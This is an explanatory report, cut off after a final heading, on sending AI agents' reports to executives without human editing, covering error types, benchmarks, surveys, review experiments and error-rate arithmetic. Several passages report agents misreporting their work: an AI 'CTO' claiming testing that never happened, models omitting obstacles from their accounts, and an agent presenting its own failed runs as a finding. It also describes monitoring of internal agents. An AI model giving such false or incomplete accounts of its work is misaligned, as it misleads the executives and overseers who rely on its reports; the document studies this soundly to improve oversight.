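# Human Review of AI Agent Reports Sent to Executives Without Editing

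## What changes when an AI agent's report reaches an executive unedited?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as databases, web search and email. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can follow a standing instruction. For example, if someone asks for last month's sales figures on the third working day of every month, the agent can collect the data, write the document and email it to them each time. Companies now use agents this way for sales decks, project risk briefs and weekly performance summaries.

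A manager or colleague normally reads an analyst's report before it goes to an executive, but an organisation can skip this step when an AI agent writes the report. Unedited delivery means sending an agent's finished document to its reader with no person able to change or stop it first. The executive is then the first person to see the report, and rarely has the time or access needed to check it. What the organisation loses depends on how often agents make mistakes, how many of those mistakes a human reader would have caught, and whether software can catch them instead. It also depends on the work editors do besides catching mistakes.

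### From request to inbox

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a chief financial officer (CFO) gets a monthly sales memo from an agent that can access the company's databases and search the web. The memo makes 40 checkable claims, meaning statements that a person with access to the sources could mark right or wrong. Of these, 28 are figures and comparisons from the company's own records, such as revenue by region and growth over the same month a year earlier. Seven give a reason for a change (northern sales fell because a distributor postponed an order), and five report something from the web, such as a competitor's price cut.

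The agent starts work on the memo by interpreting the request. The CFO asked for "sales", but the databases hold orders, invoices and payments, each with its own dates and totals, and the agent has to pick one. To retrieve the data, it writes and runs queries and searches the web. In the analysis, it joins tables, computes growth rates, compares regions with the plan and selects the changes that seem worth explaining. It then drafts the results as prose, where its choice of verb can imply that one thing caused another when the two merely happened together.

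The draft then goes through automatic checks, if anyone has built them. A simple check tests whether the regional figures add up to the total, or whether each number in the text matches a query result. A more elaborate one sends the draft to a model reviewer, a language model that checks another model's output or its own. Next, the agent uses its email tool to send the memo to the CFO. The system also stores an execution trace, a record of the agent's steps, tool calls and results, but nobody is required to read it.

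Commercial products already cover this whole sequence. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes a "Weekly Metrics Reporter" that collects data each Friday, charts it, writes a summary and sends the report to the team. The one-line description doesn't mention an editor, though a customer could presumably add one.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy problems, defines a data agent as one whose task is to query, retrieve, transform, join, summarise and act on data. It notes that a simple interface issues a single query, which the user could read, but that as an agent becomes more autonomous, it does more of the data work without the user seeing it. The survey is concerned with who can see sensitive records, but this point applies equally to accuracy.

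Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes this from the user's side. He asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for an interactive map of travel times from various cities. The model worked for several hours, launching further agents to do research and retrieving more than 2,200 specific flights along with rail schedules and road speeds. It made hundreds of small judgement calls that Mollick had no chance to comment on. The map looked impressive, but Mollick then noticed that it had only estimated travel times for many remote places, including Greenland, and told the model to find real ones. A CFO reading the sales memo is in the same position as Mollick before he noticed the estimates.

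*Data Agents* (2026) adapts a standard for self-driving cars to grade this kind of independence in data agents, using six levels from 0 (no autonomy) to 5. At level 1 the software answers single prompts, and at level 2 it can also work with databases and run code. A level 3 agent runs the entire workflow while a person supervises. A level 4 agent is reliable enough to need no supervisor, and a level 5 agent would invent new methods. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) uses the same levels and describes the human's role changing from verifying outputs at level 1 to supervising and finally to disengaging.

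The scale combines how good the agent is with whether its reports are delivered unedited, but a company can separate the two. Level 4 describes the agent's ability, while unedited delivery is a workflow decision that a company can also make with a level 3 agent by removing the supervisor. Buyers can't assume that the product will compensate for the missing supervisor. *Agents That Know Too Much* cites a survey that found the great majority of data-science agents had no explicit trust or safety mechanisms on release.

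### What an editor does to a draft

The memo's editor might be a senior analyst, a finance manager or a chief of staff. Their job title matters less than the fact that they read the draft before the CFO does and can act on it.

The most visible part of the editor's job is checking facts, such as comparing the northern region's revenue in the memo with the sales database. Questioning the method takes more skill. If the agent counted orders but the CFO thinks in invoices, the memo will mislead even if every figure matches its query result. A reader who only checks the 40 claims against the agent's own queries will miss that.

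Editors also supply context that no database holds. For example, an editor might know that northern sales dropped this year only because the sales team offered a one-off discount last spring. Snowflake's *Putting Agentic Analytics to Work* presents a 2026 survey by MIT Technology Review Insights in which 55% of executives gave insufficient business context as the top reason for poor insights from agents, and 45% cited fragmented or inaccessible data. The same executives rated agents much higher at describing what happened (83% said good or excellent) than at recommending what to do next (45%). Raghu Ramakrishnan, who is quoted in the report, attributes the gap to business constraints, risk preferences and decision authority that companies often never write down. These are executives' impressions, not measurements of quality, but they fit the example, since an agent can look up the drop in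 northern sales but may have no way to look up the discount.

An editor may also change a report's emphasis, for example by moving the loss of a large customer from the sixth paragraph to the first line and cutting a table that the CFO will never use. These edits don't affect whether any of the 40 claims is true. The Center for the Study of Financial Market Evolution (CSFME) includes similar questions of presentation in a checklist for reviewing AI-assisted financial reports. The reviewer asks whether the report identifies facts that support another interpretation, whether it separates observations from inferences, and whether the intended reader can find the inference on which the conclusion depends. CSFME also warns that editors may delete a qualification or turn a limited observation into a general one, and recommends comparing the final prose with the underlying analysis. Removing the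 editor therefore prevents editing errors but also removes a check on the agent's errors.

An editor can also stop the memo. Someone who can comment on a draft but cannot delay it is an adviser. If the agent sends the memo at nine o'clock regardless of what the adviser thinks, the delivery is still unedited.

Finally, the editor often becomes the document's accountable owner, the named person who answers for it, whoever or whatever wrote it. Apart from any legal duties, this is useful because when the CFO asks why the northern figure looks odd, somebody has to know or find out. Ownership gets harder as the volume of agent output grows. Oreskovic (2026), in *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work*, quotes Gregor Stewart, chief AI officer of the security company SentinelOne, on organisations with so much agent output to audit "that you can't truly be accountable". Automatic checks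 can plausibly take over much of the fact checking, but not ownership, because the owner has to be a person.

### Review, approval and monitoring

Companies often describe any human involvement as having a "human in the loop", which can mean very different amounts of work. Review means that a person examines the content against its sources and purpose, and can correct or reject it. Approval is a recorded decision to release the document. Either can happen without the other. A finance manager might spend an hour checking a memo against the sales database and then send it back, or might click "approve" on a phone two minutes before the deadline without checking anything. The system's record of that approval would look the same if the manager had spent an hour reading first.

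Many real workflows fall in between. Datagrid, a vendor of reporting agents, recommends that the software match records, calculate the figures, flag exceptions and draft explanations. The draft then goes to a report owner, "who resolves flagged items and approves release". If the owner looks only at flagged items, any error the software didn't flag goes out with human approval. Datagrid also advises its customers to keep human review wherever a wrong report affects an owner, a budget or a compliance decision, which would include the CFO's memo.

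Monitoring starts after a report is sent. A person or program checks sent documents, or the execution traces behind them, for signs of problems. This can lead to a correction and improve next month's memo, but the CFO may already have read this month's memo or forwarded it to the board.

Some proposals for unedited delivery add a verification log, which comes with the report and lists the claims a person or program checked, what each was checked against, and the result. The log does not give anyone the power to hold the report back, and its value depends on the checks it records.

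### How common reduced review is

No one appears to have published a count of AI agent reports that reach executives unedited. The closest figures come from surveys about agents' "insights" and "actions", published by companies that sell related products.

The survey behind Snowflake's report is more relevant. In July and August 2026, MIT Technology Review Insights questioned 400 chief data officers, chief information officers and other senior data and technology executives in eight industries. All worked for organisations with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and 36% for those with more than $10 billion. Only 24% could evaluate all the insights their agents generate. Most decide case by case, either ranking insights by risk or reviewing them when resources allow. Automated evaluation by AI agents is the primary method for 29% today, and 53% expect it to be their primary method in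 two years.

Snowflake sells a data platform on which such agents run. An "insight" may be anything from one line on a dashboard to a full memo, and an organisation that cannot evaluate everything may still read whatever goes to its CFO. But the 24% figure does show that, in most of these large companies, somebody has to choose which agent output gets checked.

Elena Kvochko, founder of Trustguard AI, told Oreskovic that automated evaluation is like a newsroom in which one agent writes and another only looks for the writer's mistakes. She insists on separate systems because she believes AI should not grade its own work. The comparison leaves out much of what a newsroom editor does. An agent that checks for inaccuracies may not have information about last spring's discount, and it is not accountable for the memo afterwards.

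JumpCloud, which sells identity and access management software, surveyed 800 IT leaders about agents' actions for *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who's Governing Them?* Half were in the United States and half in the United Kingdom, all at organisations with 200 to 2,500 employees. The share requiring human review before high-risk actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months, while the share allowing such actions with no human review rose from 11% to 26%. Now 44% rely on automated review after the fact, which is monitoring as defined above.

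The trend is less certain than the current figures. JumpCloud calls its comparisons over time "directional" because the question wording, response options and make-up of the sample changed between surveys. The company also has a commercial interest in alarm about unsupervised agents. The survey did not ask about reports. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026), a post on JumpCloud's blog, explains high-risk actions as those that run inside critical databases, production environments and communication platforms. Emailing a memo to a CFO uses a communication platform, but few IT leaders would have had that in mind when they answered.

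Two other JumpCloud results support the same conclusion without relying on a comparison over time. Among the organisations furthest along in using agents, 35% allow high-risk actions without human review, against 21% of those in the earliest stage. In a separate announcement, JumpCloud reported that human approval was in place for 48% in testing but 29% in key business deployments. The reverse would be preferable, since mistakes in testing do less harm. JumpCloud suggests that advanced teams grant more freedom because they have stronger controls elsewhere. That is possible, but the average organisation in its survey had put in place only 3.1 of 10 recommended governance and security practices.

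### What AI companies do themselves

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much they rely on their own agents. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how companies divide their computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports an estimate that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

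Anthropic took the term "led" from a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which rates the automation of a task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works end to end with little or no human involvement). At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs. More than 90% of the measured work was at level 3 or above, and none of it reached level 5. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* points out that the 90% figure includes the 26%.

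The 26% does not measure unedited work, because by definition a person approved the outputs. The scale does not specify how closely that person read them. The estimate is also rough. Anthropic had its own models rate internal records such as Slack messages, and Epoch AI calls its own first ratings on the scale "quite subjective".

Anthropic's oversight figures show how little agent activity people can look at directly. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor screens every action before it happens. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. Another system examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. Both systems look for threats and worrying patterns of behaviour,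 so a wrong growth rate in a sales memo would presumably get through.

OpenAI also keeps people involved, perhaps because its agents still fail at many tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Many of these research and engineering tasks end in code that someone can run and test, but a memo can't be checked that way.

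### First-hand accounts

The claims about sending agent-written reports to executives unedited come from vendors. No organisation without a product to sell appears to have published an account of the practice with a verification log attached. The most detailed vendor account is Object Edge's *I Let an AI Agent Run My Workday for 30 Days*, by Rohit Garewal, chief executive of a consultancy that built both the agent and the platform it runs on.

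Every Monday at 7 a.m., Garewal's agent pulls all open deals for one product from the company's customer database, validates the data and gathers the week's developments from meetings, emails and chats. It runs a second pass on deals with little information, builds a slide deck and automatically emails it to the sales leadership. This case is nearly the same as the CFO's memo. For the chief executive's daily brief, the agent prepares a document but leaves the email to the leadership team as a draft, so a person still has to send it. Garewal does not explain why only the brief requires this step.

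Garewal thinks the automatic deck is better than the manual one because it draws on meeting notes and email threads that a human compiler would miss. That may well be right, but the post doesn't count the errors in either version or describe a verification log. An editor would also have queried some of its figures. The ten rows of its activity table add up to 453 runs, but the stated total is 457. The table also lists eight weekly decks for a period with four Mondays. Both discrepancies may have innocent explanations, such as rows left out of the table or extra decks made on request, and a single question to Garewal before publication would have settled them.

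## What errors do agent-written reports contain, and how often?

The mismatched totals in Garewal's post are among the easiest errors to find, because anyone can add up a column. Most mistakes an agent can make in the CFO's memo are harder to notice. To catch them, a reader may need access to the sales database or knowledge of an event missing from the memo.

### Six kinds of error

The table gives a made-up example of each kind from the monthly sales memo.

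| Error | Example in the sales memo | How someone could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The memo reports a competitor's 8% price cut and cites a trade magazine article that does not exist. | Look for the article. |
| Wrong figure | Northern revenue appears as $4.6 million instead of $4.1 million, because the agent's query counted some orders twice. | Compare the figure with the sales database. |
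| Correct figure under the wrong definition | "Sales" of $12.3 million is the right total for orders, but the CFO means invoices. | Ask what the CFO means by "sales". |
| Unsupported cause | The memo blames a distributor's postponed order for the fall in the north, but the order was too small to explain it. | Compare the size of the order with the size of the fall. |
| Omission of something decisive | The company's largest customer has given notice in an email that the agent could read, and the memo leaves it out. | Know about the customer, or read the emails. |
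| False account of the work done | A closing note states that the agent matched every regional total to the invoices, but that query failed. | Read the execution trace. |

One mistake can fit more than one row. If the agent can't find a competitor's price and guesses it, the memo may contain a wrong figure. If the memo presents the guess as a price the agent looked up, it also misreports the agent's work. The estimated times in Mollick's travel map were a similar problem.

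All six can be silent errors, meaning mistakes that produce no visible sign of failure. The CFO will ask about a memo that arrives with an empty column because a query crashed, but probably won't question a column that the agent has filled with plausible numbers.

Omissions are hard to count. Someone who checks all 40 claims in the memo against good sources could find the nonexistent article and the double-counted orders, but none of those claims mentions the lost customer. An error rate per claim therefore excludes omissions, even though one may matter more to the CFO than a wrong growth rate.

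A false statement about how the work was done can mislead readers about the whole report, because they use such statements to decide how far to trust the rest. A CFO who reads that the agent matched every total to the invoices has less reason to ask anyone to check them again. The problem persists in recent models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reviews the system card for OpenAI's November 2026 models, the document in which OpenAI describes their abilities and safety tests. It quotes OpenAI's finding that both models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In the memo, that could mean leaving out the failed query.

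Invented sources may be getting rarer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick thinks the remaining gaps in Anthropic's newest model are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (false claims that a model makes up and presents as fact). That is one experienced user's impression, but results from a test of office work suggest the same. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, gives models projects that would take people several weeks, with thousands of source files such as emails, Slack threads and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models miss relevant files or produce unusable results. Stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that a person would only find by combining several sources. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3%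 of the 91 tasks.

This shift has a drawback for a company considering unedited delivery. Any reader can reject an unusable memo, but only someone who knows the business would notice that a good-looking one fails to mention the lost customer.

### Tests on real office work

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the automation scale that Anthropic used, has tested models on tasks that its own employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models have to gather context and use tools to complete the tasks. Epoch grades the output against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

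In that October test, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues still count a 65% score as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those outputs from an employee. They also warn against reading the score as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have earned their points on the easier items.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models, again graded by hand. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a company that chose between them on benchmarks alone would have missed a large difference in the quality of finished work. The one better result was on a data centre analysis, where two Claude models reached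 the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

An 82% score doesn't mean that 18% of the statements in a document were false. A rubric can also cover whether a chart is readable or whether a research plan contains a good idea, and a document can fail on those without a single factual error. For a sales memo, the kinds of weakness that Hong found in research tasks are more informative than the score. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. (They also preferred their own output to better human work, which matters when one model reviews another.)

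Two of these weaknesses would cause problems in the memo. An agent that relies on its first attempt may query orders, see that the query runs without an error, and never check whether the CFO wanted invoices instead. An agent that struggles to pick out key findings may give a paragraph to each of six small regional changes and leave out the customer who is about to leave.

The October test also included a clear example of an unsupported cause. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A sales agent would make the same mistake if its query for the northern region timed out halfway and it reported a collapse in northern sales in its memo. Every number in that part of the memo could still match a query result.

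A larger study from April 2026 tested work closer to the documents that executives read. Researchers at Handshake AI and McGill University built BankerToolBench from 100 junior investment banking tasks, which took human bankers an average of five hours each. The agents had to produce what a junior banker would give a supervisor, such as Excel models, slide decks and Word memos. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reports that the bankers rated no output ready to send to a client. They judged that 13% needed light edits, 19% moderate edits and 41% a major rework, while 27% were unusable. Even so, 69% of the bankers would have built on the AI's output.

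The models in that test are now several versions old, and client documents in banking have to meet a high standard. A memo that repeats the same 40 claims every month is also simpler to produce than a new financial model. Agents appear to master narrow, repeated tasks first. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. That success rate is good enough when a colleague sees the chart before it goes out and can ask for another one.

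### Why a monthly report needs consistency

In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, which measures whether models keep getting the same question right. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from questions that some model had already got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly. When they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question, those five averaged 86%. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks, which usually ask each question once, measure the best a model can do and don't show how badly it sometimes does.

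Each request for a monthly memo is a close variant of the last, with the same regional figures but a new month, a few new products and perhaps a renamed database column. The single-try score describes how good an average issue would be. But the CFO depends on the northern sales line being right in every issue, and the consistency score comes closer to measuring that.

If the agent has a 97% chance of using the CFO's definition of "sales" in each monthly memo, independently of the other months, the chance that it does so in all 12 months is 0.97^12, or about 69%. That leaves about a 31% chance that at least one memo in the year uses another definition.

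An occasional switch in what the agent counts also distorts more than one memo. If the agent counts invoices from January to April, orders in May and invoices again in June, the May memo may show a jump in sales that never happened. If the June memo takes its comparison figure from the May memo, it shows a fall that never happened either. If the agent wrongly counted orders every month, the CFO could at least compare the figures with each other, and one correction to the agent's instructions would fix all later memos.

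The exam has little to do with sales data. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and an agent that reads database tables may not have to look at any images. The AA-AnalystAgent benchmark is more relevant because it tests whether models can find and calculate figures from real spreadsheets and reports. One task is to find how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. According to OpenAI's result, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts.

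A model with that result could score much higher on a single attempt. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that was right 91% of the time would get all five attempts right on about 62% of the questions (0.91^5 ≈ 0.62). Some questions are harder than others, so the single-attempt score must be between 62.5% and 91%.

In BankerToolBench, GPT-5.4 met the standard for a useful starting point on 16% of tasks in one run, and on 13% when the researchers required three successful runs. If every task had an independent 16% chance of success on each run, the second figure would have been about 0.4%. GPT-5.4 evidently did a few tasks reliably and failed the rest nearly every time. A company deciding what to automate therefore learns more from having the agent write the company's own memo many times from past data, where the right answers are known, than from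 any average across other people's tasks.

### Failures in published reports

Tests measure how often agents fail under set conditions. Public cases show which errors got through in practice, but only those that someone later found.

In July 2025 an Australian government department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte that had cost about US$290,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of, supposedly by another academic but with a title outside her field. He concluded at once that the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (Fortune, 2025). If anyone at Deloitte or the department checked the references before publication, they missed this one. By October, Deloitte had agreed to a partial refund.

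The error was obvious to Rudge because he knew the supposed author's work. To most readers, an academic book with a dull title in a long list of references would look normal. The trade magazine article in the sales memo would also look normal, unless the CFO knew the magazine well.

KPMG, another large consulting firm, published a report on customer experience and "agentic AI" (AI agents and the systems built from them) around 28 October 2025. *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation published on 12 June 2026 by GPTZero, a company that sells software for finding invented citations, argues that the report contained errors. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*, the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London were among the organisations that disputed the report's claims about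 their use of AI. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation.

GPTZero examined all 45 citations in the report and judged that five accurately identified a real source. Another 28 roughly matched a real source but had a paraphrased title or some other false detail, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero also judged that 12 of the 33 traceable sources supported the claims attached to them, seven did in part and 14 did not. An unsupported claim is harder to dismiss as a formatting problem than a wrong title. GPTZero does, however, have a commercial interest in finding hallucinations.

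Citation errors were not a reliable sign of false claims. In a row-by-row comparison of GPTZero's two tables, only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully supported the claim. Of the 16 citations that GPTZero classed as outright hallucinations, six led to a source that did. A reviewer who checked only that each reference existed would have passed several claims that their sources did not fully support and rejected some that were sound.

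Most of the unsupported claims in KPMG's report, which was about AI agents, described AI agents that the sources didn't mention. For example, the report said the East Japan Railway Company uses AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruption, apparently based on a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. A source it cited about the Dutch telecoms company KPN uses "agents" to mean people. The report also said an Austrian electricity company uses AI agents to manage household appliances, but the best match for the citation was about the company's investment in a Swedish start-up that works with commercial and industrial customers.

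GPTZero guesses that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using agentic AI, and that the tool supplied them whether or not they existed. The sales memo could have a similar problem. An agent told to explain every regional change may give a reason for each one, even when the change is ordinary monthly variation. Explicitly allowing it to report "no explanation found" should make it less likely to invent one.

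Nobody outside KPMG knows how much checking the report received. GPTZero suspects that no human double-checked the citations, claims or sources. But it also notes that citations 32 to 40 are formatted differently and include most of the accurate ones, which could mean that a person edited them or a better tool produced them. *Incident 1563* (2026), an entry in the public AI Incident Database, lists both the system KPMG used and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

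Firms published both reports under their own names, and neither report is known to have gone from an agent to its readers unedited, so they don't show what happens when a company removes its editor. GPT-5 in agent mode did write a report about the future of journalism word for word, but finding out how many of its claims are wrong would require checking them against the sources, as GPTZero did for part of KPMG's report.

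Outsiders are less likely to find such errors in internal memos. Rudge could read the Deloitte report because it was public, and GPTZero found KPMG's report with an automated search of published documents. UBS and the NHS could object to what KPMG wrote about them. An internal sales memo may have only one reader. The northern sales manager would recognise a wrong northern figure immediately, but may not receive the memo. An error could therefore go unnoticed for more than seven and a half months, or never be found.

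Invented references should matter less in the memo, because only five of its claims come from the web. The more likely errors are real sources that don't support the claim, such as the 2019 press release, and terms taken in the wrong sense, such as KPN's "agents", who are people. Both errors can also occur with a database, where a column called "sales" can hold orders.

### An agent that reported work nobody had done

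The journalist Evan Ratliff has described a case that is closer to an internal report. For his Wired article *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives* (2025), he founded a start-up and staffed it with AI agents. The agent playing chief technology officer phoned him with a progress report, saying that user testing was complete and that performance on mobile phones had improved. None of this had happened, and the company had no development team to do the work.

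No one reviewed the update before it reached Ratliff, who, as founder, was the equivalent of the executive. He could tell it was false because he had set up the company himself and knew who worked there. An executive at a company with 2,000 employees can't rely on such knowledge. A false report that "the pricing team has finished customer testing" could sound plausible, because the company probably has a pricing team, which may well have been planning some tests.

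The case also shows why checking figures is not enough for reports about progress. A reviewer can check a sales figure against the database, but a statement that testing is complete may have no supporting record. To check that statement, the reviewer has to look for evidence that the testing took place, such as test results or the name of a person who ran the test.

Ratliff's company was an experiment, and agents in 2025 were much weaker than current ones. OpenAI's system card describes a milder fault in a much newer model, which is leaving out obstacles rather than inventing results. Either fault can make an executive think work is going better than it is.

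### The chance that a memo contains an error

Even a low error rate per claim can make an error likely somewhere in a long report. Suppose each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* claims are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each of the 40 claims in the CFO's memo has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that the memo contains at least one error is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. Memos would average 40 × 0.02, or 0.8, errors each. Over 12 months, about six or seven of the monthly memos would contain at least one error.

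The 2% is an assumption. At 1%, the chance of at least one error would be 33%, and at 5% it would be 87%. The rate would have to fall to about 0.13%, or one wrong claim in 780, for the CFO to receive an error in no more than one memo in 20.

The chance that the memo contains at least one error changes little if some kinds of claim are riskier than others. For example, the error rate might be 0.5% for the 28 figures from company records, 8% for the seven explanations and 2% for the five claims from the web. The average would still be 2%, and the chance of at least one error would rise to 56%. Most of the errors would be in the explanations, though, so a person with ten minutes to check the memo should start there.

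The result changes much more if errors cluster, so that one fault makes several claims wrong. This is likely in a sales memo because many figures can come from the same query. Suppose four queries supply seven figures each, and a faulty query makes all seven wrong. If each query and each of the other 12 claims has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the memo has 16 chances to go wrong instead of 40. The probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.98^16, or about 28%.

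The average number of errors per memo is still 0.8, because each claim is as likely to be wrong as before. The CFO receives about half as many faulty memos, but each has about 2.9 errors on average instead of 1.4. In the extreme case, where a single fault makes all 40 claims in a memo wrong, only 2% of memos would contain any errors. If the 2% rate is correct, the 55% figure is therefore too high for a memo whose errors cluster. It also leaves out omissions, such as the lost customer.

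Errors that share a cause are harder to notice from the memo alone. If a query counts some orders twice, the regional figures may all be too high, but they will still add up to the total and match the query results. An automatic check that looks only for contradictions inside the memo would pass them. A person who compared one of the figures with an independent source, such as the invoicing system, could discover the fault behind all of them.

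## How much does human review catch, and what does it cost?

Suppose an editor reads the CFO's memo, catches 60% of its errors and corrects each one. The chance that a given claim is still wrong when the CFO reads it falls from 2% to 0.8%. The chance of at least one error in the memo falls from 55% to 1 − 0.992^40, or about 27%. The editor has halved the number of flawed memos, but about three a year still get through. To reduce flawed memos to one in 20, the editor would have to catch about 94% of the errors.

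The catch rate is the share of errors that a reviewer finds. The 60% catch rate is an assumption, and the experiments closest to this situation have found lower rates.

### Managers checking budgets and job descriptions

For *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), Emma Wiles of Boston University and three researchers from Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance. About a week later, 857 of them took part in an experiment using documents much like the ones they review at work. HR managers received five job descriptions and finance managers five budget documents, all with planted errors, and they had 20 minutes to review as many as they could.

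Managers in the same field saw the same documents, but the introduction named one of three authors at random. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that reported to them and appeared on their department's organisation chart. The rest read that the author was Alex, a human employee.

The analysis included 813 people who passed an attention check, 713 of whom had submitted reviewed documents. Managers who believed they were checking an AI tool's work caught 41% of the errors on average, and about 70% of the passages they flagged were actual errors.

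Across the whole sample, calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. It did among managers whose companies already list AI agents on organisation charts, who were 23% of those surveyed. The table shows the results from the March 2026 draft.

| Outcome | All managers, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | AI already on chart, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
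|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 41% | −0.4 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| F1 score (0 to 1) | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Asked for another reviewer when a wrong request had a cost | 46% | +2.6 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% | −1.7 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 14% | +3.2 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

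The F1 score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of flags that were right, so it penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The researchers emphasise the 16% drop in this score (0.069 out of 0.44). The share of errors caught fell slightly more, by about 19% (7.1 points out of 37).

BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* gives a different figure, reporting that managers in general identified 18% fewer errors. It also reports that individual accountability dropped by 9 points and the AI's share rose by 8. Those changes match the companies with AI on the chart, while the changes in the whole sample were only about 2 and 3 points. The 18% is almost certainly the same subgroup result, from another draft or a slightly different calculation, with the condition left out.

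The latest version of the paper, from July 2026, still puts the drop at about 16%, and only at companies that already have AI agents on the organisation chart, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The experiment gives other companies no reason to expect that calling an agent an employee will make reviewers do worse.

Even the subgroup result is uncertain. If 23% of the 713 managers were in that subgroup, only about 55 of them saw each version of the introduction. Companies that put agents on their charts also differ from others in many ways, although the researchers found no similar drop when they split the managers by AI use, industry or company size.

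Managers may have asked for another reviewer to avoid responsibility or because they knew they needed help. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* reports that 98% of the comparison group asked when asking was free. The researchers then gave managers who asked three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and took three away if they had caught more. Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the extra requests amount to "people sort of passing the buck". But the managers who asked more often had also caught fewer errors. By the draft's measure, the "AI employee" label made managers in this subgroup about 17 points more likely to choose correctly whether to ask, so they seem to have had some idea that they needed help.

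Wiles explains the shift in responsibility by comparing the agent to a spreadsheet. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, she told HCAMag, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually believe that Steve had made the mistake. However, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that pairing an employee with AI can make others see that employee as mainly responsible. An editor could therefore feel less responsible for the memo and still get the blame for it.

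If review caught 41% of errors, the CFO's memo would contain an error 38% of the time instead of 55%. At 30%, the rate for managers who had AI on the chart and were told about an AI employee, it would contain one 43% of the time. A real editor might do better. The managers had about four minutes per document if they reviewed all five, and the company was imaginary, so they couldn't draw on knowledge of the company, such as last spring's discount. But they knew someone was testing their reviewing, which should have made them more careful than usual.

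Human review has worked much better in some medical settings. *For the record*, an article on AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a case in which review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced physician left it in.

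People reviewing medical notes often have a recording or a patient record to check them against, and they know what a note should contain. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment with planted errors, in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. An editor who already knew that the largest customer was leaving could likewise notice that the memo didn't mention it.

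### Programmers supervising a coding agent

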